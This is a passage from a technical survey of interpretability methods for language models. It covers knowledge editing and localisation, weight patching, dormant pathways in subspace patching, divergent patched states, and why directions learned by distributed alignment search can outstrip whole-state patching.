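Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, questioned whether a successful edit shows where a behaviour is located in a model. They studied truthfulness in a 7-billion-parameter model. An earlier method had used probes to select 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, then shifted their outputs to make answers more truthful. With that method's edits, the selected heads did far better than random ones. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, random sets often did just as well. They also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and 5 of them worked as well as fine-tuning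 the whole model, so an edit can succeed at a location that has no special role in the behaviour.

Later work has mostly supported a coarse form of localisation. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) studies models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing and editing both identified the early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, but the two ranges did not match exactly, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by measuring edit success. For individual facts, the result of tracing can depend on how the prompt is worded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16, 12 or 20 for three different wordings.

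Changing a model's answer is also easier than removing the stored fact, and where the edit is made may matter more for removal. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes components that look up a fact from later ones that extract it for the answer. Edits guided by causal tracing or attribution patching changed a larger share of the extraction weights than of the lookup weights, and the paper gives this as a reason such edits are less robust.

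In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained facts about fictional people into randomly chosen weights, so they knew the facts' true location. They then tested three existing methods for removing the facts. They scored each method by the chance that a weight from the true location would rank above a weight from elsewhere as a target of the edit, where 0.5 is guessing. The best existing method scored 0.515 on email addresses in the smaller model. A simple method restricted to the correct weights scored 0.915, as expected, and its deletions of email addresses were the hardest to reverse with further training. For phone and licence numbers, the best existing method's deletions were equally hard to reverse. These results show that a correct location can help, but not that patching would find it, because ordinary training may not confine a fact to a known set of weights.

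### Moving weights instead of activations

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* that activation patching cannot distinguish a component that retrieves new information from one that passes it along, because the patch overwrites all the information already in the state. Replacing a component's weights avoids this problem because the component still receives its ordinary inputs. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) had already copied small sets of parameters from a fine-tuned model into the model before fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues swapped weights separately at each token position.

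Four models were fine-tuned on invented facts about which actors had appeared together. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the final token restored nearly all of the new knowledge, while using them everywhere else restored almost none.

*Weight Patching* (April 2026) applies the idea to single heads and neurons. It compares a base model with a version trained to follow instructions, such as writing an answer in all capital letters.

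1. In the trained model, average the difference between states on prompts with and without the instruction. This gives a direction associated with following it.
2. Measure how closely each model's state matches that direction on the same prompt. The trained model should match it better.
3. Copy one component's weights from the trained model into the base model, run the prompt again, and calculate what share of the gap has closed, as in the recovery score.

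For comparison, the paper copied each component's activation from the trained model into the base model on the same prompt. On the capital-letters task in Llama 3.2 3B, activation patching favoured attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching favoured MLP neurons in early layers. Disabling a few of those heads badly damaged performance, but transferring them to the base model restored little of it. Transferring the early neurons restored much more.

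The two sets also appear to be connected. The paper traced which neurons supplied the 20 highest-ranked heads and compared them with the neurons found by weight patching. Across six tasks in this model, the overlap averaged 35% over all 20 heads and 54% for the best-matching head. The paper interprets this to mean that early neurons create the signal for an instruction and middle-layer heads collect and route it.

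Part of this contrast may come from the methods. An activation copied from a middle-layer head reflects all the trained weights before it. Weights copied into the same head operate on the base model's inputs, so a head that needs a signal from another trained component will score low even if it is important. Weight patching therefore tends to favour early components, just as activation patching favours later ones. The tests that transferred whole groups of components reduce this problem but don't remove it.

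The method also needs two models with the same architecture. It finds only what training changed between them, so it misses any computation the base model already performed. A component with a high score may not originate a capability, since its new weights could amplify a signal that was already present. The paper covers only six types of instruction because the others did not give a reliable direction to measure against.

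Testing every neuron exactly took about 20 days of computing for a 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 28 seconds for a gradient-based approximation. But the two methods agreed on only about half of the top 1,000 neurons in that model, so the approximation is better suited to choosing candidates for an exact test.

### What would show that a component computes a variable

The most direct test is to give the component a combination of inputs that occurred in neither run. With the earlier base prompt (3 × 4) and source prompt (5 × 6), a researcher can use path patching to give the component the first factor from the source and all its other inputs from the base.

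| What the component does | Product it writes |
|---|---|
| Multiplies the two factors | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| Relays a product from an unpatched route | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Relays a product from the patched route | 5 × 6 = 30 |

Neither run contained the product 20, so the component can't have copied it. If the model then answers 21, later components also use the new product. The result should hold for many pairs of numbers, including pairs that the researcher didn't use to find the component.

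This must be paired with evidence that the network uses the component's output in ordinary runs. Path patching can show which later components read that output, and noising can show whether the answer depends on it, although backup components can hide a real dependence. Ruling out nuisance variables still requires the control sources and single-variable changes.

A further check is whether the component's weights show how it turns the two factors into a product and let us predict what it writes for new inputs, much as the Name Movers' weights let us predict copying. Weight patching can add evidence when a suitable pair of models exists, but it can't replace this analysis of the weights.

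The mixed-input test is difficult if both factors reach the component in the same vector, because the researcher then has to patch only part of that vector, which creates other problems. The test can also fail for every component individually if many neurons each do part of the multiplication. In that case, the claim should be about the group of neurons.

Few published circuits have all of this evidence. Wang and colleagues applied path patching to the Duplicate Token Heads in the IOI circuit, and they also found that these heads attend to earlier copies of a token in random text. That supports the claim that the heads help detect repeated names. But Wang and colleagues say they lacked the time to check whether the heads' weights compare one token with another.

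## How a patch along chosen directions can use a pathway the network leaves inactive

Subspace patching replaces only the part of a state that lies along chosen directions. This makes the mixed-input test possible when both factors share a vector. It is also an obvious way to exclude nuisance variables, because a patch that copied only the part of a state that encodes the task variable would not copy the wording, the format or the answer token. The method relies on a widely held hypothesis that networks store different variables along different directions.

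For a single direction v of length 1, the patched state is

h + (v · d) v

where h is the base state and d is the change from base to source, as before. The product v · d is how far the two states differ along v. The patch copies only that difference, and everything perpendicular to v keeps its base value. In the earlier landmark example, the state changed by (0.1, 0.5), with the city in the first entry and the country in the second. Patching along (1, 0) would copy the 0.1 and leave the country alone.

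In a real network, researchers have to find v. Distributed alignment search (DAS) does this by training. It patches many pairs of prompts along a trial direction and adjusts that direction to bring the outputs closer to those the hypothesis predicts, while the network's weights stay fixed. The adjustments depend on whether the output changed as predicted, not on how the patch changed it.

### One direction made from two

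A patch along v can change the output only if the base and source states differ along v and later components respond to changes along v. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that v can get these two properties from two unrelated directions:

- A disconnected direction can vary with the input, but nothing later reads it. Setting it to any value leaves the output unchanged.
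- A dormant direction hardly varies across the task's inputs, but later components do read it. Values from real inputs leave the output about the same, while some other value would change it substantially.

Suppose a state with two entries changes by d = (1, 0) between base and source, and the gradient of the output is g = (0, 1). The first entry is disconnected because its gradient is zero, and the second is dormant because it doesn't change between base and source. Since v · d = 1/√2, patching along v = (1, 1)/√2 adds (1/√2)v = (1/2, 1/2) to the state, which changes the output by g · (1/2, 1/2) = 1/2.

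| Patch | Change in the state | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Along (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Along (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Along (1, 1)/√2 | (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 |
| Along (1, −1)/√2 | (1/2, −1/2) | −1/2 |

Copying the whole state has no effect because it leaves the second entry unchanged. The diagonal patch uses the variation in the first entry to push the second to a value it never takes in an ordinary run.

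For a direction at an angle α to the first entry, the effect is cos α × sin α, which peaks at 45°. In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) prove that an equal mixture of the two directions gives the largest effect. A training objective that favours large effects will therefore tend to find such a mixture.

### The MLP between two groups of heads

The IOI circuit is a good place to look for such a pathway. The S-Inhibition Heads are in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0), and the Name Mover Heads that read their position signal start in layer 9. The layer 8 MLP is between them, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it.

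An MLP also has many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP expands the 768 numbers of the residual stream into 3,072 neuron activations, then multiplies these by an output matrix that brings them back to 768. That matrix must map at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions to zero, so changes along them can't reach any later component.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train one direction in these neuron activations at the final token, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They patched between prompts with the names in opposite orders, such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same sentence with "Mary and John". The right answer to both is "Mary". If a patch transfers the order of the names, the Name Movers should attend to the wrong position and the model should output "John". Neither prompt produces "John" without a patch, so the patch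 couldn't produce it by copying a finished answer. The test prompts used names, objects, places and a sentence template that were absent from training.

| What they patched | Reduction in the logit difference | Answers switched to the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP state | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, readable part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
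| Residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual direction, readable part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A reduction of 100% would leave the model with no average preference between the two names. Patching one direction in the MLP removed almost half of the preference for "Mary", but patching the entire MLP state, which includes that direction, slightly strengthened the preference.

The "readable part" rows come from the main test that Makelov and colleagues propose. They split the direction into the part that the output matrix multiplies to zero and the remaining, readable part, then patch along the readable part alone. If the direction were genuine, this patch should still work. Here, removing the part multiplied to zero cut the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%.

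They also found that the unread part clearly separated the two name orders, while the readable part varied much less with the input. The parts had similar lengths (0.65 and 0.75), close to the equal mixture that the theory predicts. The MLP's contribution to the direction that the Name Movers read depended only weakly on the name order in ordinary runs, but strongly and with the opposite sign after the patch.

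The most persuasive control used an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its outputs were the same size as the real MLP's. Makelov and colleagues kept the real MLP's output and added the change that a patch caused in the random one. DAS found a direction in the random MLP that reduced the logit difference even more than the direction in the real one. The random weights contained no learned information about names, so the effect must depend on the MLP's position in the network.

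Makelov and colleagues therefore expect such directions in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The output matrix can write any direction that the later component reads, given the right combination of neurons. The residual stream entering the MLP already contains the signal, so some combination of neurons varies with it. The MLP's nonlinearity could destroy that variation but mostly didn't in GPT-2 small, where a linear regression on the neuron activations recovered the residual stream's value along a random direction with an average R² of 0.71. Patching more directions at once doesn't solve the problem, as the effect was slightly stronger with 100 directions than with one. They demonstrated the effect on only two tasks, IOI and factual recall, so the evidence for how common it is remains indirect.

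### A residual-stream direction that holds up

The residual-stream direction lost little of its effect when Makelov and colleagues removed its unread part. Later heads together read every direction of the residual stream after layer 8, so "unread" here means only "not affecting the queries of the three main Name Movers". About 91% of the direction's length lay in the 192 dimensions that affect those queries, compared with about half for a random direction.

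They also derived a direction without DAS, by calculating which change to the residual stream would most shift the Name Movers' attention between the two names. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with typically about 0.03 for two random directions. The S-Inhibition Heads were the only heads whose output along the DAS direction depended on the name order. The evidence therefore covers which components write and read the signal, as well as the effect of patching it.

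Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that patching this direction moved the output further than patching the whole residual stream did. An effect larger than whole-state patching produces is therefore not enough to diagnose a dormant pathway.

Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS on bottlenecks such as the residual stream. Everything earlier components write at a position has to pass through it, so a signal can't bypass the patch as it bypasses the MLP. Using a bottleneck lowers the risk but may not remove it. The two-entry example would work just as well in a residual stream if later components read a direction that no earlier component writes to on the task.

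### Editing a fact where it is not stored

Hase and colleagues found that ROME could edit a fact successfully at layers where causal tracing showed little effect. Dormant pathways could explain this result.

Makelov and colleagues took 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL recalled correctly, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, they trained a direction in an MLP's neuron activations at the last token of the subject, so that patching along it would make the model give the other fact's answer. This often worked, but patching only the direction's readable part or the whole MLP state had almost no effect. The direction's unread part had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the difference between the two subjects' activations, while the readable part had about 0.4.

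Such a patch is closely related to a ROME edit. If W is the MLP's output matrix, patching along v changes the MLP's output by

(v · d) Wv

ROME instead changes the matrix, replacing W with W + abᵀ for two vectors a and b. This is a rank-one edit, meaning that the extra output always points along a. For a neuron state h, the extra output is

(b · h) a

The patch and the weight edit make the same change if a = (v · d)Wv and b is chosen so that b · h = 1 for the base state. Every patch along one direction therefore has a matching weight edit. The edit acts at every token, while the patch acts at only one, but this made a negligible difference to the answers.

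Conversely, Makelov and colleagues approximated real ROME edits with interventions along a single direction. The approximations closely matched the edits in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the unread part of each direction, every rewrite score fell below 0.001, where a score of 1 means the new answer has a probability of 1. A ROME edit can apparently succeed by activating a dormant pathway through an MLP that doesn't store the fact.

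### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call these directions an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Atticus Geiger, one of the developers of DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper.

Their main objection is to the test that removes the unread part. States vary from one input to another in many directions, which can include directions that the next layer doesn't read. A genuine direction can therefore have a large unread part too.

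To demonstrate this, Wu and colleagues use a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input x into the state (x, 0, x) and computes its output with the weights (0, 2, 1), so the output is x. The third entry carries the signal, but patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected first entry with the dormant second one, also transfers x completely. They then apply the test to the genuine direction, (0, 0, 1). Its readable part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that keeps only 20% of the effect. If x is 1 in the base and 5 in the source, patching the third entry gives 5, but patching with its readable part gives 1.8.

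This calculation leaves the readable part at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1. Rescaling restores the effect here, although Wu and colleagues expect it to make the loss larger. The readable part becomes (0, 2, 1)/√5, and patching along it transfers x completely. But the readable part of (1, 1, 0)/√2 rescales to the same vector, so the suspect direction also passes the test. Without rescaling, the suspect direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the genuine one. Wu and colleagues are right that the test fails on this network, but after rescaling it fails by accepting the suspect direction, not by rejecting the genuine one. Makelov and colleagues describe the distinction between the toy network's directions as artificial, because a rotation of the hidden layer gives the suspect direction the genuine one's role.

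Wu and colleagues also regard the IOI result as a failed search. The MLP patch switched only 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets 91.6% of them right. They warn that the logit difference can exaggerate such results. If a patch lowered the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference would fall by about half without changing any answer. This is true when the model barely prefers the right name, but GPT-2 small normally prefers it by about 33 to 1. Reducing that logit difference by 46.7% leaves odds of roughly 6 to 1, which is a substantial change. Makelov and colleagues add that circuits usually spread a signal over several components, and that three components with effects of this size would be enough to switch the answer.

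The criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that DAS can then learn to make the model return the source's answer, and that the direction probably wouldn't work for other facts. This objection doesn't apply to the IOI experiment, which used separate test prompts, or to the analysis of ROME edits, which didn't use DAS.

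When Wu and colleagues reran the IOI experiment, patching one direction switched 70% of answers when the direction was in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% when it was in the MLP. A finer comparison gave 11% for the residual stream entering layer 8, 48% for the output of the layer's attention heads, and 69% for the residual stream leaving the layer. They concluded that attention adds most of the position signal and the MLP contains hardly any of it. The two groups therefore agree about where GPT-2 small stores the order of the names.

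Makelov and colleagues still disagree with Wu and colleagues about how to describe the MLP direction. In the two-entry example, patches along the two diagonals move the output by 1/2 and −1/2. One can say that the state contains no usable signal, or that it contains two signals that cancel until a patch separates them. Makelov and colleagues concede that their experiments can't completely rule out the second description and that they have no definition of a true explanation. They find cancellation less likely because similar directions exist in random MLPs, and because the signals would have to cancel almost perfectly in every MLP along the route. Wu and colleagues would treat well-supported cases as interesting evidence of "latent causal structure".

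Under either description, the MLP as a whole contributes almost no information about name order in an ordinary run, so the patch's effect is not evidence that the network uses the MLP to supply that information when it does the task. The experiment does support the narrower claim that changing the state in this way can change the answer, and that claim involves no illusion.

### States that the network never produces

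A subspace patch combines parts of two natural states into one that the network might never produce on its own. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies how often this happens and when it matters. Dormant pathways are a special case because a dormant direction responds only to values outside its normal range.

A patch can easily produce a state outside the natural range. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r. Copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shapes without this problem are boxes whose sides are parallel to the axes.

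Grant and colleagues measure divergence in real models by comparing a set of patched states with a set of natural ones. Their main measure is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the points of one set would have to move to turn it into the other. The baseline is the same measure computed between natural states. They tested three interventions in language models: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and patching with a variant of DAS. All three produced distances above the baseline. They stress that this doesn't by itself invalidate the methods or their conclusions.

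They call a divergence harmless to a claim about a computation if it doesn't change that computation's output. Suppose two values rise and fall together, so that natural states include (1, 1) and (5, 5), and later layers use only the sign of the second value. A patch to (5, 1) creates an unnatural state, but the network behaves as it would with (5, 5).

They also suggest an approximate test for this. The researcher fits a flat surface to the natural states nearest the patched one, finds the part of the patched state that lies off the surface, and adds it to many natural states. If the outputs don't change, the divergence counts as harmless.

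Harmful divergence activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit or direction that is inactive in natural states but affects the output after the patch. Grant and colleagues give an example with four inputs and three units. The network adds up the units and answers "class A" if the total is above zero:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

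| State | Units 1, 2 and 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Patched class B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |

The patch in the last row adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first class B state. The answer changes to class A, as the researcher would predict, but the change comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive in all four natural states.

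A hidden pathway can also leave the answer unchanged on the prompts a researcher tests but change it on others. In an extended version of the network, unit 3 also contributes to a third answer, class C. The patched network switches to class C when a value supplied by the context exceeds 0.75, whereas an unpatched network would not switch below 1. Ruling out every such case would require testing every possible context, so Grant and colleagues recommend at least varying the context and reporting any divergence that could affect later layers.

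Another of their examples is relevant to the dispute about cancelling signals. A network computes h₁ − h₂ + (h₃ + h₄)/2, and h₁ equals h₂ in every natural state, so they cancel. Copying only h₂ from the state (3, 3, −1, −1) into (1, 1, 1, 1) changes the output from 1 to −1, which is the source's output. The patch looks like a perfect transfer, although in ordinary runs the answer depends only on h₃ and h₄. Even if the MLP in the IOI circuit does contain cancelling signals, a patch that separates them would be poor evidence about how the model normally finds the answer.

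Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. A change that has no effect on the final output can still mislead a researcher who is studying the units in between. The size of the edit is also an unreliable guide to harm. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that a patch along one direction never moves the state further than copying the whole state would. In the two-entry example, it moves the state by 0.71 instead of 1 but still activates the dormant entry.

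### Keeping patched states close to natural ones

Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty to DAS training. For each patch, they average natural states that have the variable values the patched state is supposed to have. The penalty grows as the patched state moves away from this average in distance or direction. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without making the patches less accurate.

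They tested a second version that applies the penalty only to the directions that carry the variables. The test used artificial data with ten classes, two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise. Training with this penalty alone, instead of the usual DAS objective, lowered the earth mover's distance along the meaningful dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy was 99.9%, compared with 99.7% for ordinary DAS.

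Grant and colleagues also trained directions on either closely or widely spaced classes and tested them on the other group. Directions trained with the penalty did better on the new classes than those trained with the usual objective. Across 30 training runs, the divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy on the new classes. Those runs mixed three training objectives, so other differences between the objectives may explain part of the relationship.

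The penalty reduces all divergence along the chosen directions, whether harmful or not. Grant and colleagues say that it lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not eliminate it. Their three-unit network shows another problem with using an average as the target. The average of its two class A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which gives a total of 0. A patched state equal to this average would have no divergence by the penalty's standard, but the network would not classify it as class A.

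## Why a learned direction can have a larger effect than the whole state

In published results, patching along one direction found by DAS often moves the output further than patching the whole state. This is surprising because a whole-state patch copies everything in the state, including its value along that direction.

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared seven ways of finding a direction on 29 grammatical tasks. A typical pair is "The author near the senators", which takes "is", and "The authors near the senators", which takes "are". The score is the change in the logit difference, taken at each method's best position in each layer and averaged over layers. DAS scored much higher than the other methods. In a model with a billion parameters, it scored 10.74, compared with 3.66 for a linear probe's direction and 0.03 for a random one. DAS also scored higher than whole-state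 patching, which the benchmark includes as a baseline. Tanyel and Ayvaz calculate that it scored a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as whole-state patching, depending on model size.

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports another case, a direction for the sentiment of film reviews that scored 109.8% on a recovery scale where patching the whole state at the same site scores exactly 100%.

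Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that when a learned direction has a larger effect than the whole state, most of the excess comes from how DAS is trained. If so, the larger effect does not show that the direction isolates the variable more cleanly.

### Effects that add up to the whole

With d for the change in the state and g for the gradient, as before, a patch along v adds (v · d)v, so to first order

effect of v ≈ (g · v)(v · d)

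A state with n entries has n perpendicular directions, and the patches along them add up to d. Their effects therefore add up too:

g · d = (g · v₁)(v₁ · d) + … + (g · vₙ)(vₙ · d)

If the effects of patching each direction add up to the effect of patching the whole state, one direction has a larger effect than the whole state exactly when the other directions have a negative combined effect. For example, if the whole state has an effect of 1 and one direction has an effect of 1.2, the other directions must contribute −0.2 in total.

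In an example from Tanyel and Ayvaz, the change is d = (1, 0) and the gradient is g = (1, 1).

| Patch | Change in the state | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Along (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Along (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Along (−0.383, 0.924) | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The last two directions are perpendicular, and their effects add up to 1. The second entry is the same in both prompts, but the output depends on it. The patch with the largest effect raises this entry by 0.354, the perpendicular patch lowers it by the same amount, and whole-state patching does not change it. Patching along the variable's own direction, (1, 0), has an effect of exactly 1, so the extra 0.207 doesn't come from a cleaner copy of the variable.

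If the gradient is (0, 1) instead, this becomes the dormant-direction example from the previous section.

DAS trains one direction for many pairs of prompts, so the average effect matters. Tanyel and Ayvaz write it as

average effect of v ≈ vᵀMv, where M = average of ½(g dᵀ + d gᵀ)

Here g dᵀ is the matrix of products of each entry of g with each entry of d. In the example, M has the rows (1, ½) and (½, 0). Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, equals the whole-state effect, which is 1. Its eigenvalues, 1.207 and −0.207, are the largest and smallest effects a single direction can have. A researcher can compute this range from gradients before training a direction.

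### How the angle sets the limit

For a single pair, the maximum depends on the angle θ between g and d. Patching along d reproduces the whole-state effect, and so does patching along g. Directions between the two do better, and the best one lies halfway. It makes an angle of θ/2 with each, so its effect is the product of the two lengths times cos²(θ/2), while the whole-state effect is the same product times cos θ. Dividing the first by the second gives

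largest effect / whole-state effect = (1 + 1/cos θ) / 2

The ratio is 1.21 at 45°, the angle in the example, and 3.38 at 80°. As the angle approaches 90°, the whole-state effect approaches zero while the best direction's effect approaches half the product of the lengths, so the ratio grows without limit.

The same formula holds for many pairs if they share one gradient direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that this is nearly true at the final state (the residual stream at the last position, after the last layer) when every pair contrasts the same two answers. The median angle between the gradient and the change in that state between two prompts was 79.7°. Most of the change is therefore perpendicular to the direction that sets the logit difference, so a single direction can have about three times the effect of the whole state.

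### Why cross-entropy training ends near the top of the range

Whether DAS learns a direction with a larger effect than the whole state depends on its loss, the quantity that training reduces. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the source's answer. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the logit difference is −1 in the base run and +1 in the source run, so the total effect is 2.

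| Patch | Logit difference afterwards | Cross-entropy | Squared error from the total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole final state | +1 | 0.31 | 0 |
| A direction with twice the effect | +3 | 0.05 | 4 |

Cross-entropy is lower for the direction that overshoots, because it reaches zero only when the source's answer has a probability of 1, which the source run doesn't achieve. Training therefore pushes the direction towards the upper end of the range. The loss in the sentiment paper, one minus the patching score, also keeps falling after the score passes 100%. A squared error between the patch's effect and the total effect is instead lowest when the patch has the same effect as changing the whole input.

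A probe or a difference of means (the average state for one kind of prompt minus the average for the other) uses only the states and their labels, so neither method adjusts its direction to increase the effect of the patch. If the two states in every pair differ only along the same line, patching along the difference of means has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state.

Bao and colleagues argue that training an intervention to maximise an answer's probability makes it prone to overfitting. They proposed another loss in 2026. As Tanyel and Ayvaz describe it, the method keeps the patch used in DAS but trains it to match the source run's whole next-token distribution.

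### Changing only the loss

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested these predictions on 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The tasks came from six sources, including CausalGym, RAVEL and IOI. They began with the final state, where whole-state patching must reproduce the total effect. They optimized each loss from the same random starting directions.

| Direction | Effect, as a multiple of the total effect |
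|---|---|
| DAS with cross-entropy | 1.64–3.00 |
| DAS matching the source's distribution | 0.91–1.06 |
| DAS with squared error aimed at the total effect | within 3.0% of 1 in half the cases |
| Output gradient, without training (two-answer tasks) | 1.00 |

The ranges span the per-model medians. Of the 1,168 combinations of task and model, 1,124 had a direction that reliably beat the whole state on held-out pairs. DAS with cross-entropy beat the whole state in 1,096 of these. On two-answer tasks, the angle measured on training pairs predicted the largest possible effect with a median error of 2.1 to 5.6% in thirteen of the models. The exception was Gemma 2 9B, which squashes its final logits and so departs further from the first-order formula.

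Cross-entropy fell short almost only on one group of tasks, in which every base prompt calls for "ever". The models already gave "ever" a median probability of only 0.003 to 0.006. Lowering its logit further would still increase the logit difference, but it would barely change the probability of the source's answer, so it would barely reduce the cross-entropy loss that training minimizes.

IOI with twenty names is a different kind of exception. With a single direction, the largest possible effect was below the total effect in every model, and DAS reached only about 0.15 to 0.23 of it. For example, suppose one pair has g = d = (1, 0) and another has g = d = (0, 1). Whole-state patching has an effect of 1 on each pair, but any single direction averages ½, because increasing its effect on one pair reduces its effect on the other by the same amount. Twenty names make over forty different contrasts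 between answers. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained 16 directions together, DAS exceeded the total effect in every case.

A learned direction can also legitimately have a larger effect than the whole state if the state carries both the task variable and a nuisance variable that favours the base answer, and the direction leaves out the nuisance variable. This could explain the results on CausalGym's agreement tasks, because the two prompts often differ in the noun as well as in its number, as with "senators" and "minister". Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the pairs so that only the number changed. DAS still exceeded the total effect in all 84 combinations of task and model, by about as much as before. Changing only the noun had no effect on average. This rules out the noun as the cause, but not some other feature of plural words.

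### Effects where the whole state has none

Inside the network, a single position usually carries only part of the total effect, so Tanyel and Ayvaz had to measure the whole-state effect at each location. They did this at every second layer of six models with up to a billion parameters, on 78 tasks. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 locations that the prompt change could reach.

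Patching one location alone can understate its importance if the information there matters only in combination with information elsewhere. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore also patched each location together with one other position in the same layer and measured what that location added. DAS had a larger effect than the better of the two whole-state measurements at 15,998 locations. By this stricter standard, whole-state patching showed no significant positive effect at 4,630 locations, but DAS moved the output at 4,300 of them. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 times the total effect, but a map of DAS results would still mark these locations as important.

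The following results are for Qwen2.5-0.5B on the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". The source review is negative in half the pairs and positive in the other half. All values are multiples of the total effect.

| Location | Whole state | DAS | DAS, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
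| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Final state | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

For the last column, Tanyel and Ayvaz froze all later attention weights at their base-run values. This removed nearly all of the excess at "cherished". It changed nothing at the final state, because no attention comes after that state. Across all locations, freezing attention removed 58% of the excess but left 90% of the whole-state effect.

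Attention can magnify a small geometric advantage. A head scores each earlier position and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If a is the gradient of a position's score, whole-state patching changes the score by a · d, while a patch along v changes it by (a · v)(v · d). A learned direction can therefore raise the score even when a · d is zero. The weight also grows nonlinearly with the score. If a position starts with 1% of a head's attention, raising its score by 2 increases its share to only about 7%, but raising it by 4.6 increases it to about 50%. A learned direction may therefore raise the score enough to draw much of the head's attention when the whole state doesn't.

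The first-order formula is less reliable here than at the final state. DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 locations, mostly through attention. Ranking locations by predicted excess agreed only moderately with ranking them by the excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured.

Training toward the total effect doesn't help much inside the network, because most locations carry only a fraction of it. The squared error that worked at the final state produced a median excess of 0.09 times the total effect, compared with 0.11 for cross-entropy. Matching the source's distribution also moved the output at 3,720 of the 4,630 locations where the whole state had no significant positive effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead used each location's whole-state effect as the target for the squared error, the effect of DAS stayed close to that target.

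That agreement is partly a result of the training, since the training target was the whole-state effect. A comparison without training is more informative. Outside IOI, with effects summed over all locations, patching along the difference of means gave 0.88 times the whole-state effect, and patching along the average gradient gave 0.93 times. Patching along the direction halfway between them gave 2.11 times. Choosing a direction between the two is therefore enough to produce an effect larger than the whole state's, and cross-entropy training tends to find such directions.

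### CausalGym and the sentiment direction re-examined

Tanyel and Ayvaz found an error in CausalGym's released code that affects the comparison between methods. The code swaps the token positions of the base and source prompts. The swap has no effect in the ten tasks where the positions match, but in the other 19 the patch often reads the wrong word.

They reran those 19 tasks in five models with the positions corrected. Difference of means rose from 0.58–0.78 of the whole-state score to 0.96–0.98, and probes reached 0.96–1.00. DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as high as the whole state. The position error had therefore lowered the scores of two of the simpler methods, but it did not cause DAS to score higher than the whole state.

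Essentially all of DAS's lead came from having a larger effect at equally good positions, rather than from finding better positions. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this by rebuilding the benchmark's maps and measuring the whole-state effect at the positions where DAS did best. It was about the same as at the whole state's own best positions.

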